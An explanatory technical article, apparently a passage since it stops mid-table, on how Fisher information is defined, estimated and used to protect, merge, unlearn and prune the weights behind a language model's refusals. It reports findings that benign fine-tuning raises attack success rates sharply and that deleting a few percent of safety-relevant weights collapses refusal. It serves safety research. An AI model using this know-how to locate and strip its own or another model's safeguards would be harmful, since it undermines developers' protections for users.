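# Fisher information in safety training: how it is used to protect, merge, trace, remove and prune, and whether it finds the right parameters

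## What Fisher information measures and what it is used for

Fisher information is a quantity from statistics that Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s. It measures how much a probability distribution changes when the numbers that define it change a little. In a language model, those numbers are the weights, and the distribution is the one from which the model draws its replies. Researchers use Fisher information to rank weights and choose which to hold fixed while a model learns something new, which to alter when it should forget something, and which to delete when it should shrink. Safety researchers hope that the same ranking identifies the weights behind a model's refusals of harmful requests. Whether it does is less clear than the method's popularity suggests, partly because of how Fisher information is defined.

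### Likelihoods, gradients and safety training

A language model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a reply y, written p(y | x, θ), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, where θ is the list of all the parameters. The log-likelihood of the reply is the natural logarithm of that product. For example, a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-likelihood of about −1.02.

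The gradient of the log-likelihood is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the log-likelihood rises as that parameter increases. Training mostly consists of computing this gradient on an example, moving every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the example's reply more likely, and repeating this with the next example.

Safety training applies the procedure to harmful requests. Developers pair each request with a reply they would accept, usually a refusal, and train the model to produce it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on about 10,000 harmful prompts, with refusals written by GPT-4o. Other methods use pairs of replies and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Aligned behaviour is the behaviour that developers want from this training. It can include honesty or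 care with medical advice, but most studies that use Fisher information look only at the refusal of harmful requests.

Researchers usually measure a model's safety by its attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test prompts that it answers with a reply a judge labels unsafe. The judge is normally another language model, and a lower ASR indicates a safer model. ASRs from different test sets are hard to compare. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the two off-the-shelf chat models had ASRs of 6.2% and 7.3% on the HEx-PHI benchmark, while the off-the-shelf baseline had an ASR of about 55% on StrongReject. A low ASR also doesn't prove that a model behaves well, since a model that answers everything with gibberish scores zero. Researchers therefore also report utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

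### The definition

Fix a prompt x, and write g for the gradient of log p(y | x, θ). Different replies y give different gradients. The Fisher matrix is the average of the product g gᵀ over replies that the model itself would give, averaged again over prompts:

F(θ) = E over prompts x, E over replies y drawn from p(y | x, θ), of [ g gᵀ ]

The product g gᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th gradient entry times the j-th. The diagonal of F contains the mean squared gradient of each parameter. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) describes these values as a measure of how much small changes in each parameter would change the network's output. The off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of parameters interact, for instance when a change in one cancels a change in the other. For eight billion parameters, F would have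 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains that the expectation in the Fisher matrix is taken over the model's own distribution of outputs, so the definition does not use correct answers. Many implementations instead use the replies recorded in a data set, which gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. The prompts can be chosen freely, and a model has a separate Fisher matrix for each set of prompts. A safety Fisher is the matrix for harmful prompts, to which the aligned model replies with refusals. Guo and colleagues define theirs over the aligned model's own replies and estimate it from recorded refusals. The same computation on science questions or arithmetic gives a utility Fisher.

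### Why the Fisher predicts how far the output distribution moves

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q. It is the average of log P(y) − log Q(y) over outputs y drawn from P, and it is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. If fine-tuning moves a model's parameters from θ to θ + d, the divergence between the old model and the new one is a function of d. For small d, the first terms of its Taylor expansion around d = 0 approximate it well.

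The value at d = 0 is zero, because the two models are then the same. The slope at d = 0 is −E[g], which is also zero: the average of ∇ log p under p is the sum of ∇p over all outputs, and since the probabilities always add up to 1, that sum cannot change. What remains is the second derivative, −E[∇² log p]. Ordinary calculus gives ∇² log p = ∇²p / p − g gᵀ. The first of these terms averages to zero for the same reason as before, which leaves E[g gᵀ], the Fisher matrix. Hence

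KL(old model, new model) ≈ ½ dᵀ F d

with an error of third order in d. The divergence is generally different if the two models change places, but *New insights and perspectives* notes that the second-order term is the same both ways, so for small moves the order does not matter.

This formula links Fisher information to safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define the loss of an aligned behaviour as the drop in log-likelihood of the replies the developers wanted. If the aligned model's replies already match the desired ones exactly, that drop equals the KL divergence on the relevant prompts, and ½ dᵀFd estimates it for any small update d. Springer and colleagues call the exact-match assumption idealised, and say that weaker conditions also support their results. The restriction to small updates turns out to matter more than this assumption.

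### A model that refuses 99 times in 100

Take a model with only two possible replies to a harmful prompt, refusing and complying, and let a single number z, a logit, control the choice. The probability of refusal is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z ≈ 4.6 the model refuses with probability 0.99. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to z is 1 − p = 0.01 when the model refuses and −p = −0.99 when it complies. Averaging the squares with the model's own probabilities gives

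F = 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

which is p(1 − p), or 0.99 × 0.01. Nearly all of it comes from the one reply in a hundred in which the model complies. An estimate from recorded refusals alone would be 0.01² = 0.0001.

If fine-tuning lowers the logit by d, the quadratic formula predicts a divergence of ½ × 0.0099 × d². The model is simple enough that the exact divergence is also easy to compute.

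| Change in the logit | Probability of refusal afterwards | Divergence from the quadratic formula | True divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.989 | 0.000050 | 0.000051 |
| −1 | 0.973 | 0.0050 | 0.0070 |
| −4.6 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

The formula is nearly exact for the smallest move but too low by a factor of six for the move that matters, which makes the model comply with half of harmful requests. Fisher information is a local measure, and the formula uses only its starting value, although the curvature grows along the way. At a refusal probability of 0.5, the Fisher information is 0.25, about 25 times its starting value. It also shrinks as refusal becomes more certain, to about 0.001 at a refusal probability of 0.999, so a weight that controls a very confident refusal can look as if it has almost no effect.

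The Fisher also depends on how the distributions are parameterised, whereas KL divergence depends only on the distributions themselves. For a yes-or-no output, *A Pessimistic Approximation for the Fisher Information Measure* (2015) gives the Fisher as the squared slope of the probability p, divided by p(1 − p). If the adjustable number were the probability of refusal itself, the slope would be 1 and the Fisher about 101, though the model and its replies would be exactly the same. This dependence is a reason for caution when comparing raw Fisher values across layers with different scales.

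Real refusals are confident in this way. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions and found that half of the replies began with "I cannot provide information". With harmless instructions, the most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of replies. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show how such confidence affects the Fisher in classifiers. For weights in the last layer, the Fisher computed from recorded labels contains the factor (predicted probability − label)², which approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the correct label, so the weights most responsible for the right answer receive importance scores close to zero.

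Guo and colleagues made a corresponding measurement in a full-size model. For each block of weights, they took the largest eigenvalue of the estimated safety Fisher, which is the curvature in the block's most sensitive direction. Safety training lowered it by a factor of roughly 100 through most of the network. By that measure, refusal had become very hard to disturb. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, raised the ASR from 0% to 59.6% in the Llama version trained on 10,000 safety examples, and from 0% to 85.7% in a version trained on only 256.

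After the harmless fine-tuning, the largest eigenvalue in one of the last layer's matrices rose 11.2-fold, and Guo and colleagues treat this re-sharpening as the mechanism of the failure. But in the two-reply model, Fisher information rises as the probability of refusal falls from 0.99 towards 0.5, whatever caused the fall, so the rise could be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. Falling confidence is probably not the whole explanation, because the middle layers kept flattening while the last one sharpened.

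### The Fisher as a measure of certainty about the weights

A second reading of the Fisher comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes what the data leave uncertain about the weights by a probability distribution over them, the posterior. For a large network nobody can compute the posterior exactly. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, centred on the trained weights θ*. In the form that *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives,

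−log p(θ | data) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*)

up to a constant. The Fisher, here summed over the training examples, takes the place of the Gaussian's precision, which is the inverse of its variance. A large value means that the data pin a weight down tightly; a small value means that many other settings would have explained the data almost as well.

In the refusal example, one harmful prompt contributes a precision of 0.0099, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 logits. A fall of 4.6 logits, enough to halve the refusal rate, is then less than half a standard deviation from the centre. With a hundred such prompts, the precision is 0.99 and the standard deviation is about 1 logit, so the same fall is about 4.6 standard deviations from the centre. The amount of safety data therefore matters as much as the confidence of each refusal.

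Like the quadratic formula, the Gaussian approximation is accurate only for small changes. It also treats rises and falls in the refusal logit as equivalent, although their effects on the model differ. A fall of 4.6 logits produces a divergence of 0.64, while a rise of 4.6 logits, to a refusal probability of 0.9999, produces a divergence of only 0.036. The Gaussian assigns 0.10 to both, so it penalizes the fall too little, and the fall is the dangerous change because it makes refusal less likely.

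### Sensitive, important for safety, important only for safety

Writing on safety training often moves from the claim that a parameter is sensitive to the stronger claim that it encodes a function, which needs different evidence. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), a method that uses Fisher information to preserve refusals during fine-tuning, first refers to the parameters "most sensitive to safety behavior" and in the next sentence to weights that "encode safety-critical functions".

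The Fisher measures only a parameter's sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in it alters the distribution of replies. Suppose the model above has two ways to refuse, "I cannot" and "I can't", and that a second logit splits the refusals evenly between them. On harmful prompts, the Fisher of that second logit is 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475, which is 25 times the Fisher of the logit that decides whether the model refuses at all. A ranking by safety Fisher would put the wording logit first, although changing it could not affect the ASR. A similar problem appears in practice. On harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient in the output layer of Llama-3-8B had size 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence and 7.3 for natural replies written for each prompt. An empirical Fisher averages squares of gradients like these, so a high value can simply mean that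 the model was unlikely to produce the target string.

A parameter matters for safety if changing it, by a little or a lot, makes the model comply with requests it used to refuse. Testing this requires altering the weights and measuring the ASR. Springer and colleagues cite pruning experiments by Boyi Wei and colleagues in which deleting 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in safety, was enough to make refusal collapse. A parameter can matter for safety and still have low Fisher information, as the refusal logit does.

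To show that a parameter matters only for safety, an experiment must also show that the same intervention leaves utility unchanged, and harmful prompts alone can't show that. As a control, Guo and colleagues repeated their Fisher measurements on science questions. The last layer sharpened about 1.2-fold, compared with 11.2-fold for the safety Fisher. This is decent evidence that the fine-tuning affected safety and science differently, but it doesn't show that separate weights are responsible. The comparison covers only the size of the curvature in each block, so the most sensitive directions for refusals and for science could still overlap. Utility also fell in the run that brought the ASR to 85.7%, with the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropping from 66.5% to 52.5%.

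### Five uses of one quantity

Most of the methods that apply Fisher information to trained networks were developed outside safety research. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) tested the diagonal Fisher in six settings, including merging, pruning and learning several tasks in sequence. In each setting, it did better than a simple alternative that didn't use it. The alternatives were often weak (deleting weights at random, for example), and none of the tests involved refusals. The results support using the Fisher as a rough guide to which weights ordinary performance depends on.

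The five uses in the table treat the Fisher matrix differently, so an error in it does different harm in each. The example in the last column is a weight that controls a refusal. Because the model refuses confidently, the weight's Fisher information on harmful prompts is small even though the weight is important.

| Use | Purpose | What happens to the Fisher | Effect of a deceptively small value |
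|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Fine-tune without losing earlier behaviour | Multiplies the penalty on moving each weight | Fine-tuning moves the weight almost freely |
| Merging | Average several models into one | Multiplies each model's weights; the inverse of the summed Fishers rescales the result | The safe model's setting counts for little |
| Influence functions | Find the training examples behind a behaviour | Inverted | Examples that act on the weight look too influential |
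| Unlearning | Remove knowledge or a behaviour | Compared between data to forget and data to keep | With refusals among the data to keep, the weight looks safe to alter |
| Pruning | Delete weights to make the model smaller | Multiplies the squared weight; inverted in versions that use the full matrix | The weight is among the first to go |

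## Estimating Fisher information for a large language model

The exact Fisher matrix averages over every reply a model could give and has an entry for every pair of weights. Neither the full average nor the full matrix is feasible to compute for a model with billions of weights. Published Fisher values therefore depend on which prompts, replies and tokens researchers include, when they square the gradients, and which entries of the matrix they keep. These choices can change a weight's score by a factor of 100. Van de Ven notes that the paper that introduced EWC did not explain how to compute the Fisher, and that later papers rarely describe their own method.

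### Prompts, replies and tokens

Most estimates come from a calibration set of a few hundred to a few thousand examples. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for changing individual facts in a language model, uses 1,000 questions from MMLU with their recorded answers. It scores each weight by the average squared gradient:

F_i ≈ (1/N) Σ_n (∂ log p(y_n | x_n, θ) / ∂θ_i)²

It does this only for the matrices it will later edit, which saves memory. One 32-bit number for each of eight billion weights would take 32 gigabytes.

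The alternative is to sample the replies from the model itself. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) sampled one answer to each of 800 mathematics problems from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, and averaged the squared gradients of those answers. They used the model's full distribution, without sharpening it or cutting off unlikely tokens as chat products often do. For the model that refuses 99 times in 100, cutting off unlikely tokens could remove the one reply in 100 that supplies nearly all the Fisher information.

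Even faithful sampling gives a noisy estimate when the model is confident. If the model refuses 99 times in 100, each sampled refusal contributes 0.0001 to the average and each compliance contributes 0.98. A sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no compliance, which would make the estimate 0.0001 instead of 0.0099. With 800 replies that chance is negligible, but the estimate still has a standard deviation of about a third of the true value. If the model refuses 999 times in 1,000, even 800 replies have a 45% chance of containing no compliance.

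A reply's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-likelihoods, so its gradient is a sum over tokens too. Prompt tokens don't count, because the model didn't choose them. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng prove that if the model wrote the reply, the Fisher of the whole reply is the expected sum of the Fishers of its tokens:

F_i = E[ Σ_t f_i(s_t) ]

Here s_t is the text before token t, and f_i(s_t) is the Fisher information of the model's next-token distribution given that text. The proof uses the fact that the gradient of a token's log-probability averages to zero over tokens sampled from the model, whatever text came before. Products of gradients from different positions therefore also average to zero. They need not do so in recorded text, so squaring the gradient of the whole reply can give a different result from summing the squared gradients of its tokens.

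Response length also affects the estimate. Suppose every token has the same Fisher information f. By the definition, a refusal of 20 tokens contributes 20f and an answer of 400 tokens contributes 400f, which is 20 times as much. But training software usually divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which divides the squared gradient by the square of that number. The contributions then become f/20 and f/400, so the answer counts a twentieth as much as the refusal.

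A compromise is to keep the recorded text as context and draw only the next token from the model at each position. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) defines its Fisher information this way. One pass over the text gives all the next-token distributions, which avoids slow generation. If the recorded replies are refusals, though, every context would come from a refusal. Once a reply has begun with "I cannot", what follows is fairly predictable, so the estimate would probably depend mostly on the first few tokens.

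The next-token Fisher also has a simple form. If z_a is the logit of token a, its score before conversion to a probability, then

f_i(s) = variance of ∂z_a/∂θ_i, with a drawn from the model's next-token distribution.

A weight that raises the logits of all likely tokens equally has no effect on the distribution, so its Fisher is zero. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng found that this cancellation is large in practice. The average token Fisher in their model was 0.16 times what it would be if all tokens were equally likely, and this ratio fell to 0.04 after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A weight that separates "I cannot" from "Sure" may change the two logits very differently, but its Fisher stays small if "Sure" has almost no probability.

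### Recorded replies and the model's own

In the refusal example, the empirical Fisher from recorded refusals is 0.0001, about 99 times below the true 0.0099. The factor is the odds of refusal, p/(1 − p), so at a refusal probability of 0.999 the estimate is 999 times too low. A recorded reply that complies gives 0.98, about 99 times too high. The errors cancel only if the recorded replies comply exactly as often as the model does.

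Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, are the usual source for the warning against this substitute, although James Martens and others had raised it earlier. Their simplest example is fitting a function f(x, θ) to numbers y by least squares. Writing r for the error f − y on each example, the two matrices are

true Fisher = Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ

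empirical Fisher = Σ r² ∇f ∇fᵀ

As the fit improves, r goes to zero, and so does the empirical Fisher. The true Fisher approaches the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that gives the curvature of the loss.

Defenders of the empirical Fisher argue that recorded answers are as good as sampled ones for a well-trained model, because its predictions match the data. Kunstner and colleagues respond that this requires a model that can reproduce the true distribution of answers, and enough data relative to the number of weights. Large networks tend to have too little data to meet the second condition. They fit almost every training example, so each gradient is close to zero even where the curvature is not. Safety data add another mismatch, because nearly all the recorded replies are refusals while the model still sometimes complies.

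Kunstner and colleagues based their warning about the empirical Fisher on optimisation experiments, in which the method multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher. In a regression on Boston house prices, the empirical Fisher produced updates pointing almost opposite to the correct ones. Ranking weights requires less accuracy, so the same error may do less harm. Kunstner and colleagues also suggest that methods using the empirical Fisher often succeed because the average squared gradient reflects how much gradients vary between examples, which can be useful even when the average is a poor measure of curvature.

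They add that estimating the true Fisher need not take more compute than estimating the empirical one, because drawing one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate. This holds for a classifier, which outputs a single label, but a language model has to generate its reply token by token, so using sampled replies takes more compute than using recorded ones.

Sun (2025), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, measured the empirical Fisher's error directly. For six pairings of a classifier with a data set, he computed the exact diagonal on 8,192 examples, with a separate gradient for every possible label. The average relative error ranged from 0.17 on small images to 56.8 on spoken commands, and was 53.9 on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. An underestimate has a relative error of at most 1, so the largest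 errors must come from weights whose Fisher information the empirical Fisher greatly overestimated.

Sun's alternative includes every label without needing a gradient for each. It multiplies each label's log-probability by the square root of its probability and by a random sign ξ, adds everything up, and takes one gradient:

h = Σ_x Σ_y √p(y | x) · log p(y | x) · ξ_xy

F_ii ≈ (∂h/∂θ_i)²

The differentiation treats the square roots as constants. The random signs make products between different labels cancel on average, which leaves the true Fisher. This takes about as much compute as the empirical Fisher, and its average error was between 0.11 and 0.22 in all six tests. In the refusal example, a single draw of signs gives either 0.0079 or 0.0119, whereas a single sampled reply gives either 0.0001 or 0.98. Sun tested only classifiers. A language model has too many possible replies to sum over,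 but the same method could work on its next-token distributions, since the model already computes the probability of every token.

### Squaring before or after averaging

PyTorch and similar software normally return one gradient for a whole batch of examples. Estimating the Fisher requires squaring each example's gradient before averaging, so a careful implementation processes examples one at a time, as *FisherEdit* does. Many others square the batch's gradient instead. For two examples with gradients of 3 and −3, this gives 0 instead of 9, because the gradients cancel before they are squared.

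When replies are drawn from the model, the shortcut does no harm on average, because for a batch of B prompts, the expected value of B times the squared average gradient is the diagonal Fisher. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, relies on this fact. It does not hold for recorded replies. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the recorded examples add up to zero, so a single batch containing all of them would give every weight a score of zero.

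Van de Ven compared the options for EWC, which penalises changes to weights with high Fisher values. In his harder test, Split CIFAR-10, a small network learned to classify images into ten classes, two classes at a time. The table gives each method's total training time and its average accuracy over 30 random seeds at its best penalty strength.

| Fisher estimate | Accuracy (%) | Standard error | Time (seconds) |
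|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.91 | 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.57 | 0.72 | 668 |
| One sampled label per example | 83.77 | 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.28 | 0.77 | 817 |
| Empirical, squared after batches of 128 | 83.38 | 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.53 | 1.34 | 627 |

Using any version of the penalty helps far more than switching between versions. Van de Ven considers the exact Fisher significantly better than the approximations, but its lead over the empirical one is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. On Split MNIST, an easier test with handwritten digits, all versions scored about 99%, compared with 85.41% without a penalty. The most useful result is probably in the second row, where exact labels on 500 examples did as well as or better than labels that need less computation per example on the full data, and took less time. Exact labels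 are infeasible for whole replies from a language model, but the result suggests using computation to improve the estimate for each example before adding more examples.

The best penalty strength differed by orders of magnitude between estimators. On Split MNIST, the batched version needed a far larger multiplier than the exact one. Batch averaging could explain much of this gap. If gradients mostly cancel when averaged over batches of 128, the squared result is about 128 times smaller. Someone who copies a penalty strength from a paper that used a different estimator may therefore get almost no protection without noticing.

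### Keeping interactions between weights

All the estimates so far give one number per weight. This diagonal Fisher leaves out how changes to different weights combine. Take two weights with

F = [[1, 0.99], [0.99, 1]]

and use the cost ½ dᵀFd from the previous section. The diagonal predicts a cost of 1 for raising both weights by 1, and also a cost of 1 for raising the first and lowering the second. The real costs are 1.99 and 0.01. The diagonal thus underestimates the harmful change by half and overestimates the nearly harmless one a hundredfold. With more weights the underestimate can grow much larger. If a thousand weights all have the same effect, moving them together costs a thousand times what the diagonal predicts.

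One improvement is to keep a full block of the matrix for each layer and drop only the interactions between layers. These blocks are very large, though. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, makes each block manageable by approximating it as the Kronecker product of two small matrices.

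The gradient of a layer's weights has a simple structure. If a is the layer's input and s is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to its output, the gradient of the weight matrix is s aᵀ. The layer's exact block is then E[(a aᵀ) ⊗ (s sᵀ)], where ⊗ stands for the table of all products of an entry from one matrix with an entry from the other. K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

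F_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = E[a aᵀ] and S = E[s sᵀ]

The inverse is then A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, which is cheap to compute and is what influence functions need.

This replacement is accurate if inputs and output gradients vary independently. Suppose an input and an output gradient both equal 1 on the same half of the prompts and 0 on the other half. The true Fisher entry is 0.5, but K-FAC gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the gradient is 1 only on the half where the input is 0, the true entry is 0, but K-FAC still gives 0.25. A calibration set that mixes harmful and harmless requests could easily produce such a dependence, because some inputs and gradients are probably large only for harmful requests.

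EK-FAC repairs part of the error. It keeps the eigenvectors of A and S, which define a new set of axes for the layer's weights, but measures the sensitivity along each axis afresh. In the notation of *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), adapted to the symbols above, each fitted eigenvalue is

Λ_ii = E[ ((Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ g)_i² ]

where Q_A and Q_S contain the eigenvectors and g is an example's gradient. EK-FAC is thus a diagonal Fisher in rotated coordinates. In the two-weight example, the right axes are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, and a diagonal along those axes predicts both costs exactly. In the example with one input and one gradient, re-measuring gives the correct 0.5 or 0. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, the correction takes one extra pass over the data.

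| Method | Numbers stored for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer | Interactions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 16.8 million | None |
| Full block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | All within the layer |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | Those that fit the product A ⊗ S |
| EK-FAC | 50.3 million | Same axes as K-FAC, with corrected eigenvalues |

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compares these approximations with the Hessian itself in networks where that is possible. The block version is more accurate than EK-FAC, which is more accurate than K-FAC. The eigenvalues that EK-FAC corrects accounted for about 60% of K-FAC's total error in two comparisons and 41% in the third. Most of the rest came from the shared axes. Dropping the interactions between layers added much less error, which is encouraging for language models because no practical method keeps those interactions.

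Sampling adds error to both methods, because implementations usually sample only one label per input to compute S, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025). Implementations also tend to leave out parts of the model. *Under the Influence* excludes the token embeddings and the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for each token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the S matrix for the output layer would have 16 billion entries. Excluding that layer makes sense computationally, but it is where Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues measured large gradients for fixed refusals.

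### Using Adam's running average instead

Adam, the optimiser behind most language-model training, already keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight:

v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)(average gradient of the batch)²

In *Fishers for Free?*, Li and colleagues used the final value of v in place of the diagonal Fisher. This is a crude replacement because v squares the gradients after averaging them over the batch, uses recorded labels, and includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, v depends mainly on the last thousand or so training steps.

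The table adds Adam's average to the previous section's comparison, which covers six settings and five applications. Higher scores are always better.

| Setting | Diagonal Fisher | Adam's average | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight T5 language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Merging RoBERTa text classifiers | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 |
| Pruning 75% of an image classifier | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
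| Choosing which weights of BERT-Large to fine-tune | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Choosing a related task to train on first | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 |
| EWC on Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 |

The fifth row gives a ranking score for ten classification and regression tasks, and the other rows give accuracy or an average of benchmark scores. The detailed results are less uniform. When the candidates for a related task came from all types of data set, the diagonal Fisher ranked them better (0.312 against 0.261). In a harder version of EWC on scrambled digits, where the network had to tell apart the classes from all tasks at once, the diagonal Fisher scored 48.25%, no penalty scored 46.73%, and Adam's average scored 29.64%.

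Loading Adam's average took less than a second, while computing the diagonal Fisher took from 2.5 seconds for pruning to about 8 hours for merging the T5 models and 14 hours for the related-task experiment. But developers rarely publish the optimiser's state along with a model's weights, so outsiders usually can't use Adam's average.

EWC is sensitive to the scale of the Fisher estimate. Li and colleagues multiplied Adam's average of squared gradients by the number of examples in the Fisher's data set, a rule of thumb without a formal justification. Without this scaling, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 fell from 75.30% to 61.53%, about the same as with no penalty. Merging and pruning don't have this problem, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves their results unchanged. Other simplifications changed EWC's accuracy less. Squaring one summed gradient at the end of training gave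 75.38%, and shortening Adam's memory by setting β₂ to 0.95 gave 72.80%.

The experiments show that Adam's average, though a crude substitute, is about as useful as the "Fisher" it is compared with, but they don't show that it is a good estimate of Fisher information. That "Fisher" is itself the empirical diagonal, computed with recorded labels, so both approximations share the error that Kunstner and colleagues describe, and both may be far from the true Fisher.

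A better explanation is that these applications need only a rough ranking, which is easy to get. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng found that 71% to 78% of the weights with the highest Fisher values at the start of reinforcement learning were still in the top group at later checkpoints. If the ranking changes that slowly, old gradients are good enough. The ranking also helps identify which weights matter for ordinary learning. In their experiments, training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest initial Fisher values recovered 85% of the improvement from training all of them, far more than training a random selection of the same size.

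However, the EWC result doesn't show that the Fisher picks out the right weights, because the main comparison was with training without any penalty. A penalty that treats all weights equally might also have reduced forgetting. Li and colleagues mention a comparison with equal weights when they discuss the results, but the baseline they describe in the set-up has no penalty. Van de Ven's comparison also lacks an equal-weight control.

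A more basic problem for safety is that the substitute can't supply separate safety and utility Fishers, because nobody can choose its prompts afterwards. Adam's average reflects whatever the model trained on last, perhaps a mixture of refusals, conversation and code, and nobody can separate their contributions. It may still be a good guide to which weights matter in general, but it doesn't show which ones matter for refusals in particular.

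### Why well-learned behaviour loses its importance

As the refusal example showed, Fisher information shrinks as a model becomes more certain of its refusals. The empirical Fisher shrinks faster, because a recorded refusal with probability p contributes (1 − p)² to it, while the true Fisher is p(1 − p). Well-learned examples therefore add almost nothing to the average, although later training can still make the model forget them. Sampling the model's own replies estimates the true Fisher, which shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero, so protecting a behaviour from large changes requires a different measure.

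Liu and Chang propose one in their method EWC-DR. While computing importance, they reverse the sign of every logit before converting the logits to probabilities. If p̃_k is the resulting probability of class k and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, the importance of that class's final-layer weights becomes

E[ (y_k − p̃_k)² (∂z_k/∂w_k)² ]

Reversing the logits gives a confident correct answer a very low probability, so its importance is high. In the two-reply model, the reversal swaps the probabilities of refusal and compliance. The method then computes the gradient as if the recorded reply had been the compliance, which gives 0.98 instead of 0.0001. This is about 99 times the true Fisher, so it is better treated as a new importance score than as a more accurate estimate of the Fisher.

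The reported gains are large. On 100 ImageNet classes, with half learned first and the rest in ten further steps, final accuracy rose from 5.76% with EWC to 58.94%. In a model that learned four image-and-text tasks in sequence, forgetting of the second task fell from 90.66% to 27.48%, with almost no change in how well the model learned new tasks.

Some of this improvement may come from the scale of the importance values, though. For images of one class, the final-layer importance for the correct class was 0.219 with EWC and 41.38 with EWC-DR, so the same multiplier produces a penalty nearly 200 times as strong. Liu and Chang report a sweep of penalty strengths only for their own method. Their code also squares the gradients of whole batches, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the reversal from that of the batching.

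Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, tuned the penalty separately for each method and found that EWC-DR's advantage over EWC became much less consistent. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other unusual renderings of objects, EWC-DR scored 56.9% against EWC's 59.8%. The two methods did equally well on a series of language tasks, and EWC-DR did much better at labelling regions of images (30.8% against 9.5%). Liu and Chang used different tests, so these results don't refute theirs, but they suggest that logit reversal doesn't improve on EWC for every task.

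Wiest's own repair, improved elastic weight consolidation (IEWC), divides out the size of the error instead. For each example, let r be the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's outputs and s = ‖r‖² its squared length. The importance matrix is

M = average of g gᵀ / (s + τ)

where τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Wiest sets it to 1% of the median s. In the two-reply model, g and r are the same number, so without τ every recorded refusal contributes exactly 1, however confident the model is. The table compares the four scores for a recorded refusal at different levels of confidence, with the true Fisher averaging over both replies.

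| Probability of refusal | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | EWC-DR | IEWC without τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 1 |

The constant τ partly brings back the old problem that examples the model has learned well contribute less. If a typical refusal in the calibration set has a probability of 0.99, one with a probability of 0.999 contributes only 0.5. IEWC still depends on how strongly each weight affects the outputs, but only slightly on how well the model has learned the example.

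To test this, Wiest rescaled every method's scores to the same average and chose the penalty strength on separate validation data before running the final test. This removes the differences in scale that complicate the earlier comparisons. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-R over ten class orders, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average score on three tasks from TRACE, a benchmark for teaching language models new tasks in sequence.

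| Method | ImageNet-R (%) | TRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 28.08 | 56.97 |
| EWC with the empirical Fisher | 64.16 | 57.03 |
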